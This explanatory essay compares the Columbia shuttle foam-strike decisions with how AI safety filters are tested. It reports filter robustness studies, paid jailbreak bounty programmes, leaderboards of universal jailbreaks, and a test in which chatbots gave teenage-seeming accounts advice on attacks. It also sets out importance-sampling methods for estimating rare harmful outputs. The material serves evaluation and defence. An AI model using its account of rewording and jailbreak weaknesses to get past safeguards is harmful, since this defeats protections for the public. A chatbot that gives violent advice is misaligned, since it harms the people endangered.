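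Some managers had decided that the strike was not serious before the calculations began. On 17 January, a United Space Alliance manager wrote in an e-mail that RCC was "extremely resilient" and that the piece of foam did not look big enough to be a serious threat. The manager also mentioned an analysis showing that an orbiter could return safely with a penetrated panel. This was presumably the analysis NASA did after Atlantis was damaged in 1992, which covered holes of up to a quarter of an inch in the hottest panels.

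Other managers recognized the danger. On 22 January, Ham asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed the shuttle's systems integration office, replied with a capitalized "NO" and named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. The board concluded that the key managers had asked the right question but done little to get an answer.

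### Three requests for pictures

The US military had telescopes and other equipment that could photograph an orbiter in space. NASA staff asked for such pictures three times.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the launch photo group | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
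| 21 January | Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager | Lambert Austin | Austin asked a military support office what it would need to take pictures |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack told Rocha the next day that the orbiter office was not asking for pictures |

The military began preparing to take the pictures on the morning of 22 January. When Ham heard about it, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, whose members wanted the pictures, and later said she had not known they did.

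The cancellation was mainly a response to Hale's and Austin's calls, but the team took it as a final refusal of its own request. A United Space Alliance manager had told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", but nobody could say what that meant. To get pictures, the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous, which they could not do without pictures. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a shuttle was safe, but the board found that managers had instead required them to prove that it was unsafe.

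Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. The next day, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own office, but he declined because he believed the programme's managers would still have to agree. He became more comfortable after Boeing's engineers finished the remaining case, a gouge about 30 inches long near the landing-gear door, and predicted no burn-through. On 27 January, he and several other engineers agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue, although most still wanted pictures.

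On 29 January, NASA had one more chance to get pictures of the shuttle when two officials at its headquarters discussed an offer of help from the Defense Department. Managers had already decided that the strike was not dangerous, so NASA accepted the offer only on condition that the work did not interfere with anything else, and the military took no pictures.

Managers did not want pictures of Columbia's wing because, they said, turning the orbiter to show it would interrupt the experiments, earlier pictures of orbiters had been poor, and nothing could be done about damage anyway. The board found no evidence that anyone at NASA, Boeing or United Space Alliance had checked how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know how good they could be.

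Pictures might still have missed the hole. In its rescue plan, drawn up after the accident, NASA assumed that the first pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to inspect the wing on a spacewalk. The crew could not see panels 1 to 11 from the cabin, and Columbia carried no robotic arm on this flight, but NASA concluded that the spacewalk would have been easy. Rocha had asked on 19 January whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but received no answer.

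### The object that nobody noticed

The Air Force later found another clue in its radar records: an object that had drifted away from Columbia on 17 January, the same day that analysts found the foam strike on film. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published a technical appendix on what the object could have been made of, and the impact tests supported the idea that it was a piece of the broken panel.

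That identification is plausible but unproven, since nobody recovered the object. Even if someone had spotted it at once, it would not have shown by itself that the wing had a hole, but together with the film it would have been a strong argument for an inspection. Different organizations held the two pieces of evidence, and nobody had a reason to compare them because NASA had not told the military that part of the wing might be missing.

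### Could anyone have saved the crew?

Pictures of the damage would be useful only if NASA could act on them. Ham told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that there was not much they could do about damage, and other NASA officials repeated this after the accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ordered NASA to find out whether this was true, according to the board's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003). NASA's planners were to assume that managers recognized the damage early and quickly decided to attempt a repair or rescue, without regard to risk.

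In the resulting plan, a spacewalk on the fifth day of the flight reveals the hole, and the crew begins to save supplies. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air would run out first. By resting more, the seven astronauts could have made them last until the morning of 15 February, two weeks after the day they died.

The rescue would have depended on Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for a launch on 1 March. Technicians working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. That would have left five days for a launch, and according to records, the weather would have allowed one. A crew of four would have flown Atlantis close to Columbia, and Columbia's astronauts would have crossed over in spacesuits. All eleven would have returned in Atlantis, and Mission Control could have sent the empty Columbia into the Pacific.

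The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this plan "challenging but feasible". It left no room for a serious delay and would have exposed Atlantis to the same kind of foam loss. Managers would also have had to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight, when they cancelled the request for pictures.

A repair was less promising. Two astronauts would have reached the wing with a ladder from the cabin and packed the hole with metal tools and scraps of titanium. A bag of water, frozen by the cold of space, would have held the metal in place. The crew would then have tried to survive long enough to bail out before landing. NASA's team also considered making the orbiter lighter and flying a gentler re-entry, but Today reported that the team did not expect any of these measures to work alone. The team planned for a hole six inches wide, much smaller than the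 one foam later made in the test on panel 8, so the real repair might have been harder.

Nobody can say whether a rescue would have succeeded. But the belief that nothing could be done did not justify failing to look for damage, because nobody had examined the options before relying on that belief.

### What was hidden

NASA knew about the foam strike within a day, sent film of it to hundreds of people, and estimated the foam's size and speed well. Mission Control told the crew about the strike because reporters already knew. The engineers also knew that the foam might have hit the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), and their own calculation left open the possibility of a hole.

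Nobody had measured how large a piece of foam a panel could withstand, and NASA could not have learned this just by looking at Columbia. NASA also did not know the condition of the left wing after the strike, but only because the crew could not see the damaged part and NASA did not arrange for anyone to look at it.

The claim that the weakness stayed unseen until the loss is therefore only partly true of Columbia. Before the flight, nobody knew how little resistance the panel had to a large piece of foam, but once the foam had struck, there was a specific reason to suspect damage and a specific place to inspect. Even the engineers who worried most were often thinking about damage elsewhere. Rocha's most serious remaining case was damage near the landing-gear door, and two landing-gear engineers, one at NASA's Johnson Space Center and one at its Langley Research Center, arranged simulations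 of a landing with two flat tyres.

The Mission Management Team met for the last time on 31 January, the day before re-entry. The foam came up once, when Page said that NASA would rush the crew's film of the tank to analysts after Columbia landed.

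## Do AI safety filters pass routine tests and fail on unusual inputs?

Many do. Several filters that anyone can download catch most of the harmful texts in public benchmarks but far fewer in a set written to be unfamiliar. However, the strongest commercial filters have had few serious failures in thousands of hours of deliberate attack. Some AI safeguards also fail on ordinary requests.

Routine scores for filters are less impressive than the panel's inspection record. Developers often report a score called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of blocked texts that really are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that the filter blocks:

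F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), a filter that uses the internal signals of the model it protects, averaged 0.836 on benchmarks of written requests. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 16 per cent of harmful requests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 0.79 to 0.83 on two public benchmarks for its gpt-oss-safeguard filters, and noted that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better. So filters pass routine tests only in the sense that they score well enough for companies to use them, while Columbia's panel 8 had no known defect that NASA considered unacceptable.

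### Why a filter can score well and still miss

A filter's rule comes from its training examples, so its score for an unfamiliar kind of text is an extrapolation. If most of the harmful examples named a chemical, the filter may have learned to look for chemical names. The boundary between harmful and harmless inputs may also lie very close to ordinary ones. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made four image filters block harmless pictures by making changes that people could not see. Such filters are brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input can make them fail abruptly.

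A test can have the same gaps as the training examples. Developers commonly train a filter on part of a collection of texts and test it on the rest. The test texts are new to the filter, but they come from the same writers and cover the same subjects, so the score measures how well the filter handles texts similar to its training examples. If the test texts are also in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score partly measures what the filter has memorized.

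The texts people send in ordinary use may also differ from those in the test. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen without any bad intent. People adopt new slang, paste in long documents or ask about things that nobody was discussing when the developers collected their examples, so a test that was fair at first can be out of date a year later.

Finally, some users look for misses. Someone whose request is blocked can change it and try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

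1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal and a service can close the attacker's account.

These causes need different responses. More varied training examples can fill gaps around the boundary, and a test written by other people can show how much the score depended on familiar material. A labelled sample of real traffic can reveal distribution shift. Testers have to attack a filter to find out how well it resists a determined attacker.

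### What 3,000 clean results would show

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 3,000 harmful requests and it catches every one. The rule of three, used earlier for the shuttle's safe returns, puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate at 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That is a good result, but the filter could still miss up to 1,000 of every million harmful requests of the same kind.

The bound depends on the 3,000 cases being independent. If the developer made them by rewording 300 requests ten times each, they might provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases, and the bound would be closer to 1 per cent.

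It also says nothing about other kinds of request. Suppose that 10,000 of the million harmful requests are in a language missing from the test, and that the filter misses 40 per cent of those:

| Harmful requests | Number | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the test | 990,000 | At most 0.1% | At most 990 |
| In the missing language | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | At most 0.5% | At most 4,990 |

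One per cent of the requests would then account for at least 80 per cent of the misses. If people with harmful aims found the weakness and all switched to that language, misses would rise to 400,000 without any change in the filter or its test score.

### Ten filters and 145 unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters, from makers including Meta, Google and IBM, on 1,445 English prompts. Public collections supplied 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless conversations. The other 145 prompts were new, and Young expected a good filter to block 135 of them and allow ten. Each filter judged each prompt once, and its score was its pass rate.

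Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, 85.3 per cent. Its score also fell the most on unfamiliar material, dropping 57.2 percentage points from 91.0 per cent on the public prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones.

Comparing these scores directly is misleading because 38 per cent of the public prompts were harmless, against only 7 per cent of the new ones. A filter that allowed everything would get only the harmless prompts right, so it would score 31 points lower on the new set even though it caught no harmful prompts in either set. The last two columns of the table correct for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught. These estimates use Young's totals and assume that each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

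| Filter | Public score | New score | Fall in points | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
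| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% |

The correction does not change the main result. Qwen3Guard missed about 9 per cent of the harmful public prompts and about 70 per cent of the harmful new ones, and the other two filters that scored well on the public prompts also did much worse on the new ones. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall of 26 points almost disappears, because it missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Young gives no separate scores for the tenth filter, which caught only 4.5 per cent of harmful prompts overall.

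Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalize, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because its gap was the smallest. This is a poor way to choose a filter, because one that blocked nothing would have no gap on harmful prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and mishandled a third of the harmless ones. The score on new prompts is more useful than the gap, provided the developer also counts false alarms.

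The new set has only 145 prompts, but chance could not explain the largest falls. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points either way, much less than a fall of 57 points. The margin matters for comparisons between filters, and several attack categories had only ten prompts each. It also covers only chance variation in which prompts were included. Young based the new prompts on attacks that seemed likely to succeed, so they may be harder than a typical harmful request.

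Some of the labels are also questionable. The prompts Young presents as attacks include a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund and a question about how a company would detect a disinformation campaign. A filter meant to stop dangerous instructions could reasonably allow both. Young reports high agreement between annotators on the new prompts, 0.89 out of 1, but annotators can agree on a definition of harm that a filter's makers never adopted. Still, Qwen3Guard caught about 40 of the 135 prompts labelled harmful. For that to match its 91 per cent on public prompts, about two-thirds of the labels would have to be wrong, leaving only about 44 truly harmful prompts.

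Contamination could explain the gap, since a filter's makers may have trained it on the public prompts. Overfitting could also explain it. An overfitted filter relies too much on features peculiar to its training examples, and it might have learned the style of the public prompts without ever having seen them. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that distribution shift could also be responsible.

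The study could not separate these explanations because the new prompts were unpublished and their harm was also usually less explicit than in the public ones. A better test would add unpublished prompts in the style of the public benchmarks. Contamination would be an unlikely explanation if Qwen3Guard did well on those prompts, and the leading explanation if it did badly.

Whatever the cause, the misses were concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. Across all the filters, the error rate was 9 to 28 per cent in the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and about 55 per cent on two public collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). In the five categories of new prompts that Young reports separately, it was 77 to 97 per cent. This supports the second claim in the comparison with Columbia, that the inputs that get past a filter differ in some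 identifiable way from those in the routine test.

Young also had five of the filters judge all 1,445 prompts under seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's score varied the least, by only one point, which Young took as a sign that it had learned general ideas about safety. ShieldGemma-2B's varied by almost 21 points. But Qwen3Guard was also the filter that did so much worse on new prompts, so a steady score under different instructions is weak evidence of how a filter will handle different requests.

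Two filters also sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, occasionally with the harmful material they were supposed to stop. A simple count of right and wrong classifications could easily hide this failure. Young's software flagged it in 13.6 per cent of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1 per cent of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's, though Young checked only a sample by hand.

### Filters trained and tested against attack

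Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one filter for requests and another for replies, using examples written largely by AI.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should block and allow. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and replies covering each rule. Other programs translated and reworded the examples and added known types of attack. The researchers also included harmless texts, so that the filters would not learn to block every mention of chemistry. This method addresses gaps in the training examples, but only those that the researchers anticipate or their programs cover.

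Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

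The prototype blocked too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with these filters refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14 per cent without them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of attack were on the prototype, not on the version with this low rate of false alarms.

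One apparent universal jailbreak in the prototype test turned out to be a software fault. The filter had detected the harmful reply, but the system kept sending text for a short time afterwards. A test of the filter alone would not have found the fault.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the exercise, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. That makes sense for complicated weapons, but a single answer could be enough to cause other kinds of harm. The Decoder reported that the researchers did not claim to have stopped every universal jailbreak, and Anthropic suggested using the filters alongside other protections.

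Further testing found serious weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a later build of the 2025 design with three new designs. The main change was a filter that assessed each reply together with the request that prompted it. They counted a failure as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

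| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then a fuller one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design, and the one serious failure took 30 hours to find. None of them got it to answer all eight questions. The design refused about 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests and added about one-fortieth as much computing as the most compute-intensive design in the table.

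These rates count methods discovered per query. They are not miss rates, because an attacker who has found a working method can use it repeatedly. They also depend on who was attacking. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The evidence weakly suggests that the final design is stronger than the 2025 one. The two designs had 14 serious failures in total. If they were equally hard to break and each query had the same chance of finding a failure, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that the final design had at most one of the 14.

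Anthropic used a similar approach for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026. According to SC Media, a public programme of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but it did find two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks. Automated attacks, mostly on simple hacking tasks, succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that someone claimed to have bypassed the safeguards soon after the launch, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

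Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch ordinary users' harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, passing the query to a less capable model. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent in the earlier study, because a session can contain many requests, the safeguards covered more subjects, and some of the triggers were correct. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company still chose to block some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin.

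OpenAI has reported similar progress. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training of the model itself, so the figures do not measure the filters. OpenAI also reported that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests taken from real use and human attacks, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Requests from real use help with distribution shift because they show what users actually ask.

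According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods, then used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Like NASA's inspections for pinholes, the reruns cover only known problems.

### What independent testers found

Companies choose the attacks, the questions and the definition of success in their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues), which tested the leading models of four companies against the same attacks. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from known techniques, choosing 1,000 at random and having an expert put together the other 500. They also prepared 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and computer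 attacks.

The researchers tested the attacks in three rounds to save money. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the subject, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
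|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The kinds of attack that defeated two of the models hundreds of times never produced a universal jailbreak in the other two. Calling AI safeguards in general either fragile or robust would therefore be wrong about half of the models in this test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class that other companies already had defences against.

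Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks is a strong result, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of all such attacks could still be universal. Timm and colleagues estimated that their techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3 per cent would be more than 300,000 attacks. They also tested only fixed attacks. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers can be more effective against strong safeguards, though they need more resources.

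The automated grader's errors may also have hidden some successes. People checked a sample of 600 responses and found that the grader had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks. If it missed the same share for every method, a method that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fall short of the threshold. The error rate probably varied between methods, since the grader still identified hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues did not think these errors changed the ranking of the models, which is reasonable given how far apart the results were.

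The test covered complete services, in which the model's training and any filters worked together. This may explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model had refused only 59 per cent of hacking requests in OpenAI's test. The two tests also used different attacks and different standards of success, so a reader could not predict one result from the other.

Other observers have also seen improvement but do not claim that the problem is solved. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduced Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes safeguards as improving but still vulnerable. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) stated that no generative AI system was immune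 to malicious use, even with safeguards.

Chatbots can fail without a clever attack. In hundreds of tests, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers to ask ten chatbots about school attacks, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time, according to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026). The tests covered complete chatbots, so the results do not show which safeguards failed or whether each service even had a separate filter. But a routine benchmark of similar questions would probably have revealed failures this common, which makes them more like a part flown despite failing inspection than like the loss of Columbia's panel.

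## Can rare failures of AI systems be measured before they happen?

Some rare failures can be measured before they happen. Researchers can now estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular request, even if it does so only once in tens of thousands of tries. They have no comparable way to estimate how often people will send a kind of request that no tester thought of, and that rate is often more important for a safety filter.

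Rare failures matter because people use these systems so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one in a million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

### How much plain testing can prove

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing such software would take. If a program has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester would have to run it for about ten billion hours, on average, to see it fail once.

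| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record should give. For an observer who knows nothing else about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, they put the chance that it will run for a further time t at

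t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one in a million chance of running another billion. Under the rule of three, a tester needs three billion trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

Engineers can often test a physical part faster by applying a heavier load than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this seldom works for software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. Fixing faults as they appear also helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. In one test record they analysed, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the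 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Developers who patch jailbreaks as testers find them can expect similarly diminishing returns.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. An aircraft controller that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

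Safety filters are easier to test at scale than aircraft controllers, because developers can run many copies at once and need not wait for real users. If a filter took a tenth of a second per text, 1,000 copies could process three billion texts in three and a half days. The hard part would be finding three billion independent harmful texts that represent real use, and labelling them correctly. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes a similar point about software in general. Cheap computing had made enormous tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is right.

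Aircraft makers analyse how their software works as well as testing it, which makes a clean test record more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, an engineer who is already 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults can expect about 10n more hours without a failure after observing n. They think engineers cannot currently understand systems that learn from examples well enough to have that confidence. Without that understanding, they argue, even a failure rate of one in a thousand is hard to establish, because testers must draw their cases at random from real use and judge every result correctly.

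### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, using probabilities calculated from the text so far. The model can therefore refuse a request a thousand times and then give a harmful answer to the same request.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often language models produce harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, and then randomly sampled 10,000 more. A trained classifier scored every answer for harmfulness.

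| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 230 for Llama-3.1-8B and from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. A request counts as a failure even if it got 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer, so these figures don't mean that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully 74 per cent of the time. A test with one answer per request would have made four of the five models look almost perfectly safe. It could also have ranked the models wrongly, because Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

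With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the count. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have failed even if the model had refused every time. The judge seems to have done better than that, because an error rate above about two in 100,000 would have produced more apparent failures than Olmo-3-7B had. At two in 100,000, false alarms could explain only about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

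These are failures of trained models, and only part of the result carries over to separate filters. A filter normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending an identical request to an input filter 10,000 times reveals nothing new. An output filter receives a different reply each time. A service with an output filter fails when the model writes a harmful reply and the filter lets it through:

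chance of failure = chance of a harmful reply × chance that the filter misses that reply

If a model wrote a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the filter missed 5 per cent of such replies, the service would fail once in 200,000 tries. The developer has to measure that 5 per cent on the rare harmful replies the model itself writes. A developer who measures it on a benchmark assumes that those replies resemble the benchmark's examples, but they may be more oddly worded.

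Rewording a request is the nearest equivalent, for an input filter, to asking again. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The rewrites kept roughly the same meaning but could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

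The researchers checked the effect by drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and to 61 per cent of the most dangerous rewrites. The researchers did not run the rewrites through a filter. A filter that relies on particular words could be just as sensitive to rewording, and a developer could test this with little computation, since the filter would need to score each rewrite only once.

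### Sampling where failures are common

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it would probably reveal nothing about a failure that happens once in a million answers. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce the work. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration:

1. Make a version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often.
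2. Draw answers from the altered version and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful answer, divide the probability that the original model would write it by the probability that the altered version would. The result is the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers drawn, including the harmless ones.

Anyone with access to both versions can calculate the probabilities in the third step by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. As a formula, with p for the original model's probability of an answer x, q for the altered version's, and k for the number of answers drawn, the estimate is

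(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a request: a refusal and two harmful answers, A and B. The last two columns show a typical sample of 100 answers from the altered version.

| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Times drawn | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.50 | Not counted | 50 | 0 |
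| A | 0.00008 | 0.30 | 0.000267 | 30 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 |

The weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, which is exactly the original model's chance of a harmful answer. If the tester had drawn 100 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if the altered version rarely gives one of the harmful answers. For example, a third harmful answer, C, might have probability 0.0003 under the original model and 0.0001 under the altered version, which would raise the true risk to 0.0004. In 99 out of 100 samples of 100 answers each, C never appears and the estimate stays near 0.0001, a quarter of the true risk. In the remaining one, C appears with a weight of 3 and raises the estimate to about 0.03, which is 75 times too high. The estimates average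 out to the right value over many samples, but almost every one is wrong, and usually too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

Mistakes by the judge can also change the estimate greatly. In the example, a refusal would have a weight of about 2, so if the judge wrongly marked one of the 50 refusals as harmful, the estimate would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.02.

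Angell and colleagues made their altered models by comparing each model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave a direction in those signals associated with refusing, and partly removing it made the model refuse less often. They could also keep the answers close to ones the original might write by blending the two models' probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Their risk estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

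The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that they reach only through a website. Tuning the altered version also requires examples of the failure, and Yang and colleagues point out that finding them can itself be a rare-event problem.

The comparison with ordinary sampling covered only requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about risks far below one in 10,000. Yet the published estimates include one for Phi-4 of 5 in a trillion, which is 20 million times smaller. That is much further outside the validated range than NASA's engineers went with Crater, where the factor was 400. The formula here has a better foundation than Crater's because it is an exact identity, not a curve fitted to tests. But the identity can't show whether the altered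 model has left out a whole kind of harmful answer, and ordinary sampling can't check an estimate that low.

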